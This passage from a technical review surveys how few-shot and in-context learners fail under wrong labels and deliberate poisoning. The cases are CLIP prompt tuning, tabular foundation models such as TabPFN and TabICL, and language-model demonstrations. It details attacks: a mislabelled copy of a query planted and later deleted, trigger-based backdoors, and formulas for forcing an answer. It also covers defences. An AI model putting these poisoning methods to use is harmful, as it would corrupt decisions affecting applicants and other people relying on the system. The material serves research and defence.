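Results are similar with real labelling errors. Food101N consists of web photographs of 101 dishes, whose labels are often wrong. With four to 32 examples per class, NA-MVP scored between 76.1% and 77.0%, and SACP between 77.5% and 77.8%. TecoPrompt reached 78.7%. *Seeing is Believing* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposed VisPrompt, which reached 79.2% by letting each image adjust the prompt. None of these studies gives a zero-shot score for this test, but Wu and colleagues measured 77.3% on Food101, which has the same classes. Going from four to 32 examples per class raised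 NA-MVP's accuracy by less than a percentage point, and even clean examples did not help ordinary prompt tuning on Food101, so most of the accuracy evidently comes from the names of the dishes rather than the training examples.

### Where the class name is weak evidence

Training examples help most with classes that CLIP recognises poorly, but CLIP is also least reliable for checking the labels of those classes. When the task was to identify aircraft models from clean labels, prompt tuning reached 27.1% accuracy, while the linear classifier that started from the class names but could move away from them reached 34.5%. Keeping a classifier close to the class names protects it against wrong labels, but also prevents it from learning what the names don't convey.

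Satellite images are difficult for the same reason. A larger version of CLIP scored 42.9% on EuroSAT's ten land types without examples. With an eighth of the labels wrong, VisPrompt, which used a smaller encoder, scored 43.2% with one example per class and 82.8% with 16. With half the labels wrong, it scored 28.3% with one example per class and 67.7% with 16. The method tolerates errors well once it has many examples, but few-shot learners by definition have few. Li and colleagues reached 92.4% on EuroSAT with 40% patterned errors, but they trained on the full collection of 13,500 images.

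Similar classes cause mistakes even where CLIP is strong. TecoPrompt changes a label only if its matching of images to classes has confidently assigned the image to the same other class for eight passes in a row. On OxfordPets with half of the 592 labels wrong, it changed 234 labels and got 222 of them right. Six changes replaced a correct label with a wrong one, for example by relabelling a Bengal cat as an Egyptian Mau. These mistakes persisted from pass to pass, so requiring more passes would not necessarily have caught them.

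The benchmark may understate this problem. Niu and Xue say that patterned errors replace the correct class with a similar neighbour, whereas Shao and colleagues, who follow the same protocol, say that they replace it with a designated successor. If that means the next class on a list, many of the mix-ups are between classes that CLIP can easily tell apart. Wu and colleagues tested the harder case by giving each mislabelled image the wrong class that CLIP rated most likely. With half the labels wrong, the accuracy of prompt tuning fell from 73.1% to 66.6% on pets, but by less than two points on the other three collections they tested.

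### When CLIP is wrong too

The class name is useful because it provides evidence that doesn't depend on whoever labelled the images. If CLIP had labelled the wildlife photographs, checking them with CLIP would confirm its mistakes. Geng, Bao and colleagues warn that biases from pretraining can carry over into the labels their method corrects and affect some classes more than others.

A confident error by CLIP can even cancel a correct label. Li and colleagues' own remedy applies the softmax twice, which reduces an example's influence on training to nearly zero when CLIP assigns almost all its probability to a different class. This raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 79.3% across nine full datasets with 40% patterned label errors. But the calculation does not check whether CLIP or the label is correct. If CLIP classifies a jackal with an unusual coat as a fox with near certainty, the correct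 label "jackal" has almost no effect, even though the classifier could have learned from that example.

The synthetic tests also contain no photographs that belong to none of the task's classes, and Geng, Li and colleagues leave these to future work. As with clustering, a method that replaces labels may move a deer from the jackal folder to another one, where it is just as wrong.

### Images made to match the text

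All these tests use accidental errors or random changes to labels. An attacker could start with a fox labelled "jackal" and search for a faint change that solves

$$\max_\delta\;\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,t_{\text{jackal}}\big)$$

where $f$ is CLIP's image encoder. If the search succeeds, the class name supports the wrong label, and a method such as CRoF gives it full weight. The attacker needs only the public model and the name of the class. MetaAttacker, by comparison, has to know the other images in the support set.

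An attacker can also change most of an image's embedding without affecting how well it matches its class name, as long as it does not come too close to another class name. In the example at the start, a real jackal's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.27 to its class name. If the embedding has length 1, its component along the text embedding is 0.27 and its component at right angles is 0.96. A classifier that averages image embeddings will include the attacker's change in its average. LeFCert, which also uses class names, limits the effect of a few such images by trimming extreme distances, but the methods for wrong labels have no guarantee against them.

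## What happens when the examples are read in context rather than trained on?

Unlike prompt tuning and linear probing, in-context learning fits no parameters to the support set. The model instead receives the labelled support examples, known as the context, as input alongside the query and predicts the query's label. SNAIL, one of the networks that MetaAttacker damaged in 2020, already worked this way.

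Two kinds of model now learn from examples in context on a large scale. Language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, called demonstrations. Tabular foundation models do the same with rows of a table. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes the two best-known tabular models, TabPFN and TabICL, as transformers pretrained on many synthetic tables. This pretraining resembles meta-training.

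Tables are much larger than few-shot support sets. The second version of TabPFN accepts up to 10,000 rows, and most experiments below use between 400 and 2,400 rows in two classes. One bad row among 2,400 is a far smaller share of the data than one bad photograph among 25, and it would hardly matter if the model averaged the examples of each class.

### Why one example can fix a linear model's answer

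The clearest theoretical result is for a very simple transformer. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, study a single attention layer without the usual softmax. Its practice tasks are linear regressions, in which hidden coefficients $w$ produce each label as $y_i=w^\top x_i$. The layer's output is a sum of four terms, but with the initial weights that the theorem assumes, three of them stay at zero throughout training. For a query $x_q$ and $M$ examples, this leaves the prediction

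$$\hat y=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,x_i^\top W x_q$$

where pretraining determines the matrix $W$. This is what a linear model would predict after one gradient step. If its coefficients start at zero, one step on the squared error makes them proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$, and $W$ sets the step size in each direction.

An attacker now replaces one example with $(x_a,y_a)$. Let $R$ be the contribution of the other $M-1$ examples. The prediction becomes

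$$\hat y=R+\frac{1}{M}\,y_a\,x_a^\top W x_q$$

To force any chosen answer $y_{\text{bad}}$, the attacker solves for the label:

$$y_a=\frac{M\,(y_{\text{bad}}-R)}{x_a^\top W x_q}$$

A solution exists unless the denominator is zero, which has probability zero if $x_a$ is a random draw from the usual distribution. The attacker can also keep any nonzero label and solve for the input instead.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, each 1 or −1, the true rule is $y=2x$, and $W=1$. With 40 examples, the prediction for a query at $x_q=1$ is 2. An attacker can change it to −2 by replacing one example with an input of 1 and a label of −158. With 400 examples, the label would have to be −1,598. A longer context makes the forged label easier to spot but does not prevent the attack, because the formula does not discard outliers.

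Anwar and colleagues then attacked larger GPT-2-style transformers with eight layers and softmax attention, using 40 examples per task. Changing the input of a single example brought the prediction close to the attacker's target. An attacker who changed only labels generally had to alter several examples to do the same. Longer contexts made the models harder to attack if the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but not if the attacker could alter a fixed share of them.

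Adversarial training helped considerably. Models trained against attacks on three examples also resisted attacks on seven, and a short period of extra adversarial training worked about as well as adversarial training from the start. Training against altered inputs reduced accuracy on clean tasks only slightly, while training against altered labels reduced it somewhat more. This is direct evidence on altered support examples, which most studies of adversarial training for image classifiers don't provide, but it comes from synthetic regression tasks with 20 input values.

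The attacks transferred poorly between the larger models, even when those models differed only in their random initial weights. The formula for the linear model did not steer the larger ones towards a chosen answer either, though it made their predictions worse.

An attacker is more constrained in classification than in regression. A label must be one of the existing classes, so an attacker cannot use a value such as −158, and softmax attention limits the weight that any one example can receive. Experiments are needed to determine how much influence a single example can have within these limits.

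### One mislabelled copy of the query

In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested the simplest attack of this kind. The attacker knows the query in advance, copies its row exactly, gives the copy the wrong label, and replaces a random row of the context with it. This resembles feature collision on images, but the attacker doesn't need optimisation or any knowledge of the model.

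The experiments used recent versions of TabICL and TabPFN on 30 public two-class datasets, with contexts of 432 to 2,400 rows. Alparslan counted only queries that the model had classified correctly before the attack, about 1,300 for each model. The table shows the percentage of these predictions that changed.

| Mislabelled copies | TabICL | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 65 |
| 2 | 79 | 90 |
| 3 | 94 | 97 |
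| 5 | 99 | 99 |

A control shows that the false label causes the harm. When the copies carried the true label, only one prediction in the experiment changed for the worse. A single correctly labelled copy fixed 79% of TabICL's original mistakes and 84% of TabPFN's.

The attack is also hard to notice from overall performance. For the other test rows, the average AUROC changed by at most 0.001.

The effect varied widely between datasets, which the averages do not show. A single mislabelled copy changed every prediction on a set of brain-wave recordings and none on a set of pulsar measurements. The difference probably comes from how certain the model was beforehand and what else the context contained. For the seventeen queries that had a genuine duplicate with the true label in the context, a single mislabelled copy never changed the prediction.

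### Two routes to the same mistake

TabICL and TabPFN reach their predictions differently. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that a nearest-prototype rule applied to TabICL's final embeddings came within about one percentage point of the model's own accuracy. The same rule failed on TabPFN, whose predictions instead resembled a weighted vote among the context rows. Making all the weights equal reduced TabPFN's accuracy from 87% to 49%, about the same as always choosing the most common class.

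If TabICL works much like a prototypical network, one row among hundreds should have little effect on it. Alparslan found that the prototypes barely move, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 to their original directions, but the query's embedding does move. For predictions that changed after one mislabelled copy was added, the similarity between the query's old and new embeddings averaged 0.78, and after five copies it averaged 0.51.

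This reverses what happens in an ordinary prototypical network, where a bad example shifts the prototype and the query's embedding stays fixed. In TabICL, the query passes through 12 layers in which it can draw information from every context row, including its own mislabelled copy. Of the 25 genuine rows nearest to the query, about one had the wrong label before the attack and about 21 did afterwards. The nearest-prototype rule is only an approximation, though. After one mislabelled copy was added, about a quarter of the queries whose predictions changed were still closer in angle to the correct prototype.

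The version of TabPFN that Alparslan tested makes its prediction by an explicit weighted vote among the context rows. Each row's weight depends on the query, the weights add up to one, and the probability of a class is the total weight of its rows. The prediction changes as soon as rows with the wrong label hold more than half the weight. For predictions that changed, the weights were divided as follows, in per cent.

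| | Mislabelled copies | Genuine rows of the wrong class | Rows of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | – | 11 | 89 |
| One copy | 31 | 45 | 23 |
| Three copies | 72 | 24 | 4 |

The first row covers the predictions that one copy later changed. The copy usually received more weight than any other single example, but less than half the total. It changed the prediction because genuine examples of the wrong class also gained weight, to about four times their earlier share. Three copies usually won the vote on their own. The measurements do not show whether the query's representation shifts towards those of the genuine examples or theirs shift towards the query's.

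### Models trained on the same table

Alparslan also trained three conventional models on the same poisoned tables. One mislabelled copy changed 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions, 52% of CatBoost's (a model that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees), and 1.8% of a logistic regression's. The weakness is therefore not specific to in-context learning.

The random forest's result follows from bagging, the usual training method for such forests. Each tree is trained on a random sample as large as the table, and a given row appears in about 63% of these samples. A fully grown tree trained on the copy will send the query to the same final branch as the copy and return the wrong label, so a majority of about 63% of the trees vote for the wrong class. Logistic regression has only one coefficient per column, so it cannot bend its boundary around a single row. This limit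 also lowers its accuracy on clean data.

CatBoost was about as vulnerable as TabICL on average, but on different datasets. On the pulsar data, one copy changed more than half of CatBoost's predictions but none of those made by either in-context model. The two in-context models were vulnerable on much the same datasets.

In-context learning can change when a poisoned row takes effect. A poisoned row affects a trained model only after the next round of training, so the owner has a chance to check the data first. The owner of an in-context model whose context never changes also has that chance. But some systems reread the context from a working database for each prediction. A new row then takes effect at once, and the attacker can delete it as soon as the prediction is made. Alparslan gives the example of an employee who records past cases and also submits an application of their own. The employee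 could enter a copy of the application as a past case with the desired outcome, wait for the decision, and then delete the copy.

Some systems fit a large table into the model's input by selecting only the rows most similar to the query. An exact copy of the query is certain to be selected, and there are then fewer genuine rows to offset it, although those that remain are the most similar ones.

### Triggers, scattered errors and genuine rows

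An attacker who does not know the query in advance can plant a backdoor instead. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this on two collections of network traffic, where the task is to tell malicious connections from harmless ones. Each context held 2,000 rows, half from each class. The attacker created a trigger by setting a few columns of some rows to ten standard deviations above the mean, and labelled those rows harmless. The model should then label malicious queries harmless if they contain the same trigger.

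With ten such rows, or 0.5% of the context, the attack succeeded 96% of the time against TabPFN and 99.7% against TabICL on the first collection, and 100% and 99.7% of the time on the second. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed above 99% even when a fifth of the context carried the trigger. The image backdoor described earlier usually required the attacker to alter the whole support set, but the table trigger is much cruder, because the attacker places it in the context openly and a check for extreme values would find it.

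XGBoost, another model built from decision trees, was immune in this experiment only because Nassiri and colleagues trained it on clean data. The result confirms that the attack works through the context, but it doesn't show that XGBoost would resist a backdoor in its own training data.

Scattered wrong labels did much less damage than the trigger. With 20% label corruption, which only marked malicious rows as harmless, TabPFN still reached 98.9% accuracy on the first collection and 99.6% on the second. TabICL fell to 88.2% and 86.9%, with large differences between runs. The experiments don't show why TabICL is more sensitive.

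In the weakest attack, the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context. Filling up to 20% of the context with rows close to the opposite class did no systematic harm, even to the 10% of queries nearest that class. In the image experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, genuine pictures pushed accuracy below chance. But their search chose the entire support set and used the correct answers to the queries. Here the attacker followed a fixed rule, most of the context remained random, and the classes were very easy to separate.

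Biloš and colleagues compared several attacks on 24 more varied datasets and refitted XGBoost and a small neural network on the same corrupted contexts. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Change to the context | TabPFN | TabICL | XGBoost | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of the most central rows | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Flip the labels of rows near the class boundary | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
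| Add a mislabelled row at the centre of a class | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Replace each value with its rank in the column | 8.0 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 4.3 |

The first and last attacks were designed to exploit how TabPFN and TabICL compare rows. Biloš and colleagues conclude that they expose weaknesses specific to such models, because the neural network lost less accuracy. This conclusion is doubtful because XGBoost lost more than either in-context model when central rows had flipped labels, and nearly as much as TabPFN when ranks replaced values. Both in-context models also started with higher accuracy (about 88%) than XGBoost (86%) and the neural network (85%).

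The third row of the table is the most useful comparison with Alparslan's attack. A mislabelled example at the centre of a class barely lowers average accuracy, but one on top of a particular query usually changes that prediction. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the safety of an individual prediction.

### One bad demonstration among four

Demonstrations for language models are closer in number to the support sets of few-shot learning. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) uses two tasks that a model cannot solve without demonstrations. In one, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which. If the demonstrations are 4 ? 3 = 7, 6 ? 2 = 8 and 1 ? 7 = 8, the answer to 5 ? 2 should be 7. A corrupted fourth demonstration, such as 9 ? 5 = 4, follows subtraction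 instead. In the other task, invented words stand for colours and objects.

The experiments used four open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Corrupting one of four to eight demonstrations lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case. Accuracy still fell when seven of eight demonstrations were correct. The damage also depended on the corrupted demonstration's position in the list, although each demonstration was equally good evidence.

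Most of the new mistakes followed the corrupted rule. In the arithmetic task, the rule accounted for 81% of one model's wrong answers and 71% of another's. Both figures are clearly above the roughly 50% expected if a model picked at random between the two possible wrong operations.

Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal vectors to see where this happens. The classifiers could detect both the correct and the corrupted rule in the early and middle layers, but a preference for one answer appeared only in the late layers. Near the final layer of one model, the bad demonstration lowered the probability of the correct operation from 53% to 39% and raised that of the corrupted one from zero to 22%.

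They also located attention heads, the parallel units a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input, that responded strongly to the corrupted demonstration. Switching off a few of them improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, while switching off random heads reduced it. The gain varied widely between models and never exceeded 2% in the second-largest one. Finding the heads also requires prompts in which the experimenter already knows which demonstration is wrong.

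### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

Correctly labelled demonstrations are not always useful. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave language models 32 labelled sentences from film reviews and asked them to classify further sentences as positive or negative. The researchers then reversed the meaning of some demonstrations and corrected the labels to match. For example, a sentence calling a film wonderful became one saying that the writer can't call it wonderful, and its label changed from positive to negative.

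Editing all 32 demonstrations reduced accuracy on ordinary sentences from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing demonstrations with neutral facts, such as a sentence about the sunrise, did only mild harm, so the drop was not simply a failure to identify the task. Qiu and colleagues argue that the edited sentences change what the model infers about the inputs it will receive. A model that relies on surface wording may learn from them to associate "wonderful" with "negative".

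The damage depended heavily on the model. The largest versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, which are much newer than Llama-2, were almost unaffected on film reviews. On hard logic puzzles, where the edits added distracting facts but left the answers unchanged, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, while the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. We can therefore infer little about the best current models from the Llama-2 figures. However, the experiments used edits chosen in advance and did not test an attacker who searches for the most harmful correct demonstration.

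### Why models follow some wrong labels and ignore others

A simple probability calculation explains much of the pattern. Let $p$ be the probability that a model gives to the wrong class before it sees any mislabelled copy of the query, and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance it allows for any label to be wrong. If it treats $b$ mislabelled copies as independent evidence, the odds of the wrong class against the right one become

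$$\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{b}$$

With one copy, these odds favour the wrong class exactly when $p > \varepsilon$. A model will therefore predict the copy's label if it was already somewhat uncertain about the query, or if it assumes labels are rarely wrong.

This fits Alparslan's measurements of TabPFN fairly well. Before the attack, the wrong class had an average probability of 11% on queries where one copy changed the prediction, and 3% on queries where it didn't. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the formula predicts that one copy raises these to 70% and 37%. The measured averages were about 77% and 33%. Three copies would change the prediction even in the second group, and a genuine duplicate with the true label would cancel one of the copies. The 5% was chosen to fit the data, so the match is only suggestive, but it does support Alparslan's argument that the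 model's inferences from the forged evidence are sound.

The formula also suggests why TabPFN tolerates scattered errors. When 20% of labels are wrong but none of the affected rows is a copy of the query, most rows that resemble the query still have the right label.

For language models, $p$ depends on what the model learned in pretraining. A model that already understands film reviews can classify them without any demonstrations, so a few wrong labels have to outweigh strong prior knowledge to mislead it. It has no such knowledge about an invented word or an unknown operator, so it depends entirely on the demonstrations. Without them, the models that Jiao and colleagues tested got at most 8% right on the invented words and between 32% and 42% on the operators, where guessing would give about 33%.

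But a single bad demonstration did more harm in those tasks than sound reasoning can explain. With three demonstrations for addition, one for subtraction and an error rate of 5%, the same kind of calculation gives odds of 361 to 1 for addition. The models had enough evidence to choose addition but often failed to use it. A better model could avoid this mistake, but no model can tell from the context alone that a well-placed copy in a table is forged.

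Greater ability may not protect a model against labels that are all wrong in the same way. Qiu and colleagues cite 2023 work by Jerry Wei and others in which larger language models learned a changed relation between inputs and labels from the prompt. They also cite a 2024 explanation of this result, that larger models draw on a wider range of features. A model that reads its demonstrations more accurately should be less confused by an odd but correct one, but it may also follow a consistent set of false ones more closely.

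### Controlling and checking the context

Alparslan proposes three safeguards for tabular models. The first is to restrict write access to the data the system uses to build the context, and to the programs that select the rows. Anyone who can change either can influence predictions without altering the model. Many employees need to read the data, but far fewer need to overwrite past entries.

The second safeguard is to record the context used for each prediction, including where the rows came from. Without this record, nobody can reconstruct why the model gave its answer if an attacker deletes a poisoned row after use. The record doesn't prevent the first wrong decision, but it makes an investigation possible and may deter people who know they could be found out.

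The third is to check the context before every prediction, because any query could be the target. Searching for exact duplicates of the query found every mislabelled copy in the experiments and needed neither a model nor a threshold. It also flagged the roughly 2% of ordinary queries that have genuine duplicates. As with detectors for image support sets, most alarms will be false if attacks are rare, so an alarm justifies a closer look but does not prove poisoning. The system could, for instance, predict again without the duplicate and ask a person to decide only if the answer changes, though Alparslan did not test this.

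The duplicate check fails if the attacker changes the copy slightly. A search for near-duplicates would catch some of these rows but raise more false alarms. It would still miss a row that looks different in the table but lies close to the query in the model's embedding. An attacker needs to know the model to build such a row, and may well know it, since several of these models are public. The duplicate check would also miss rows with a trigger, which need not resemble the query until the attacker adds the trigger to the query.

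Defenders can also change the context themselves. Djilani and colleagues gradually replaced parts of it with adversarially altered rows that kept their correct labels, without changing the model's weights. On a set of credit applications, this raised accuracy on altered queries from 9.9% to 41.2%, while an adversarially trained conventional network reached 81.5%. They assumed that the attacker could change only the query and that the rest of the context was clean, so the result doesn't show whether the method protects against a poisoned context.
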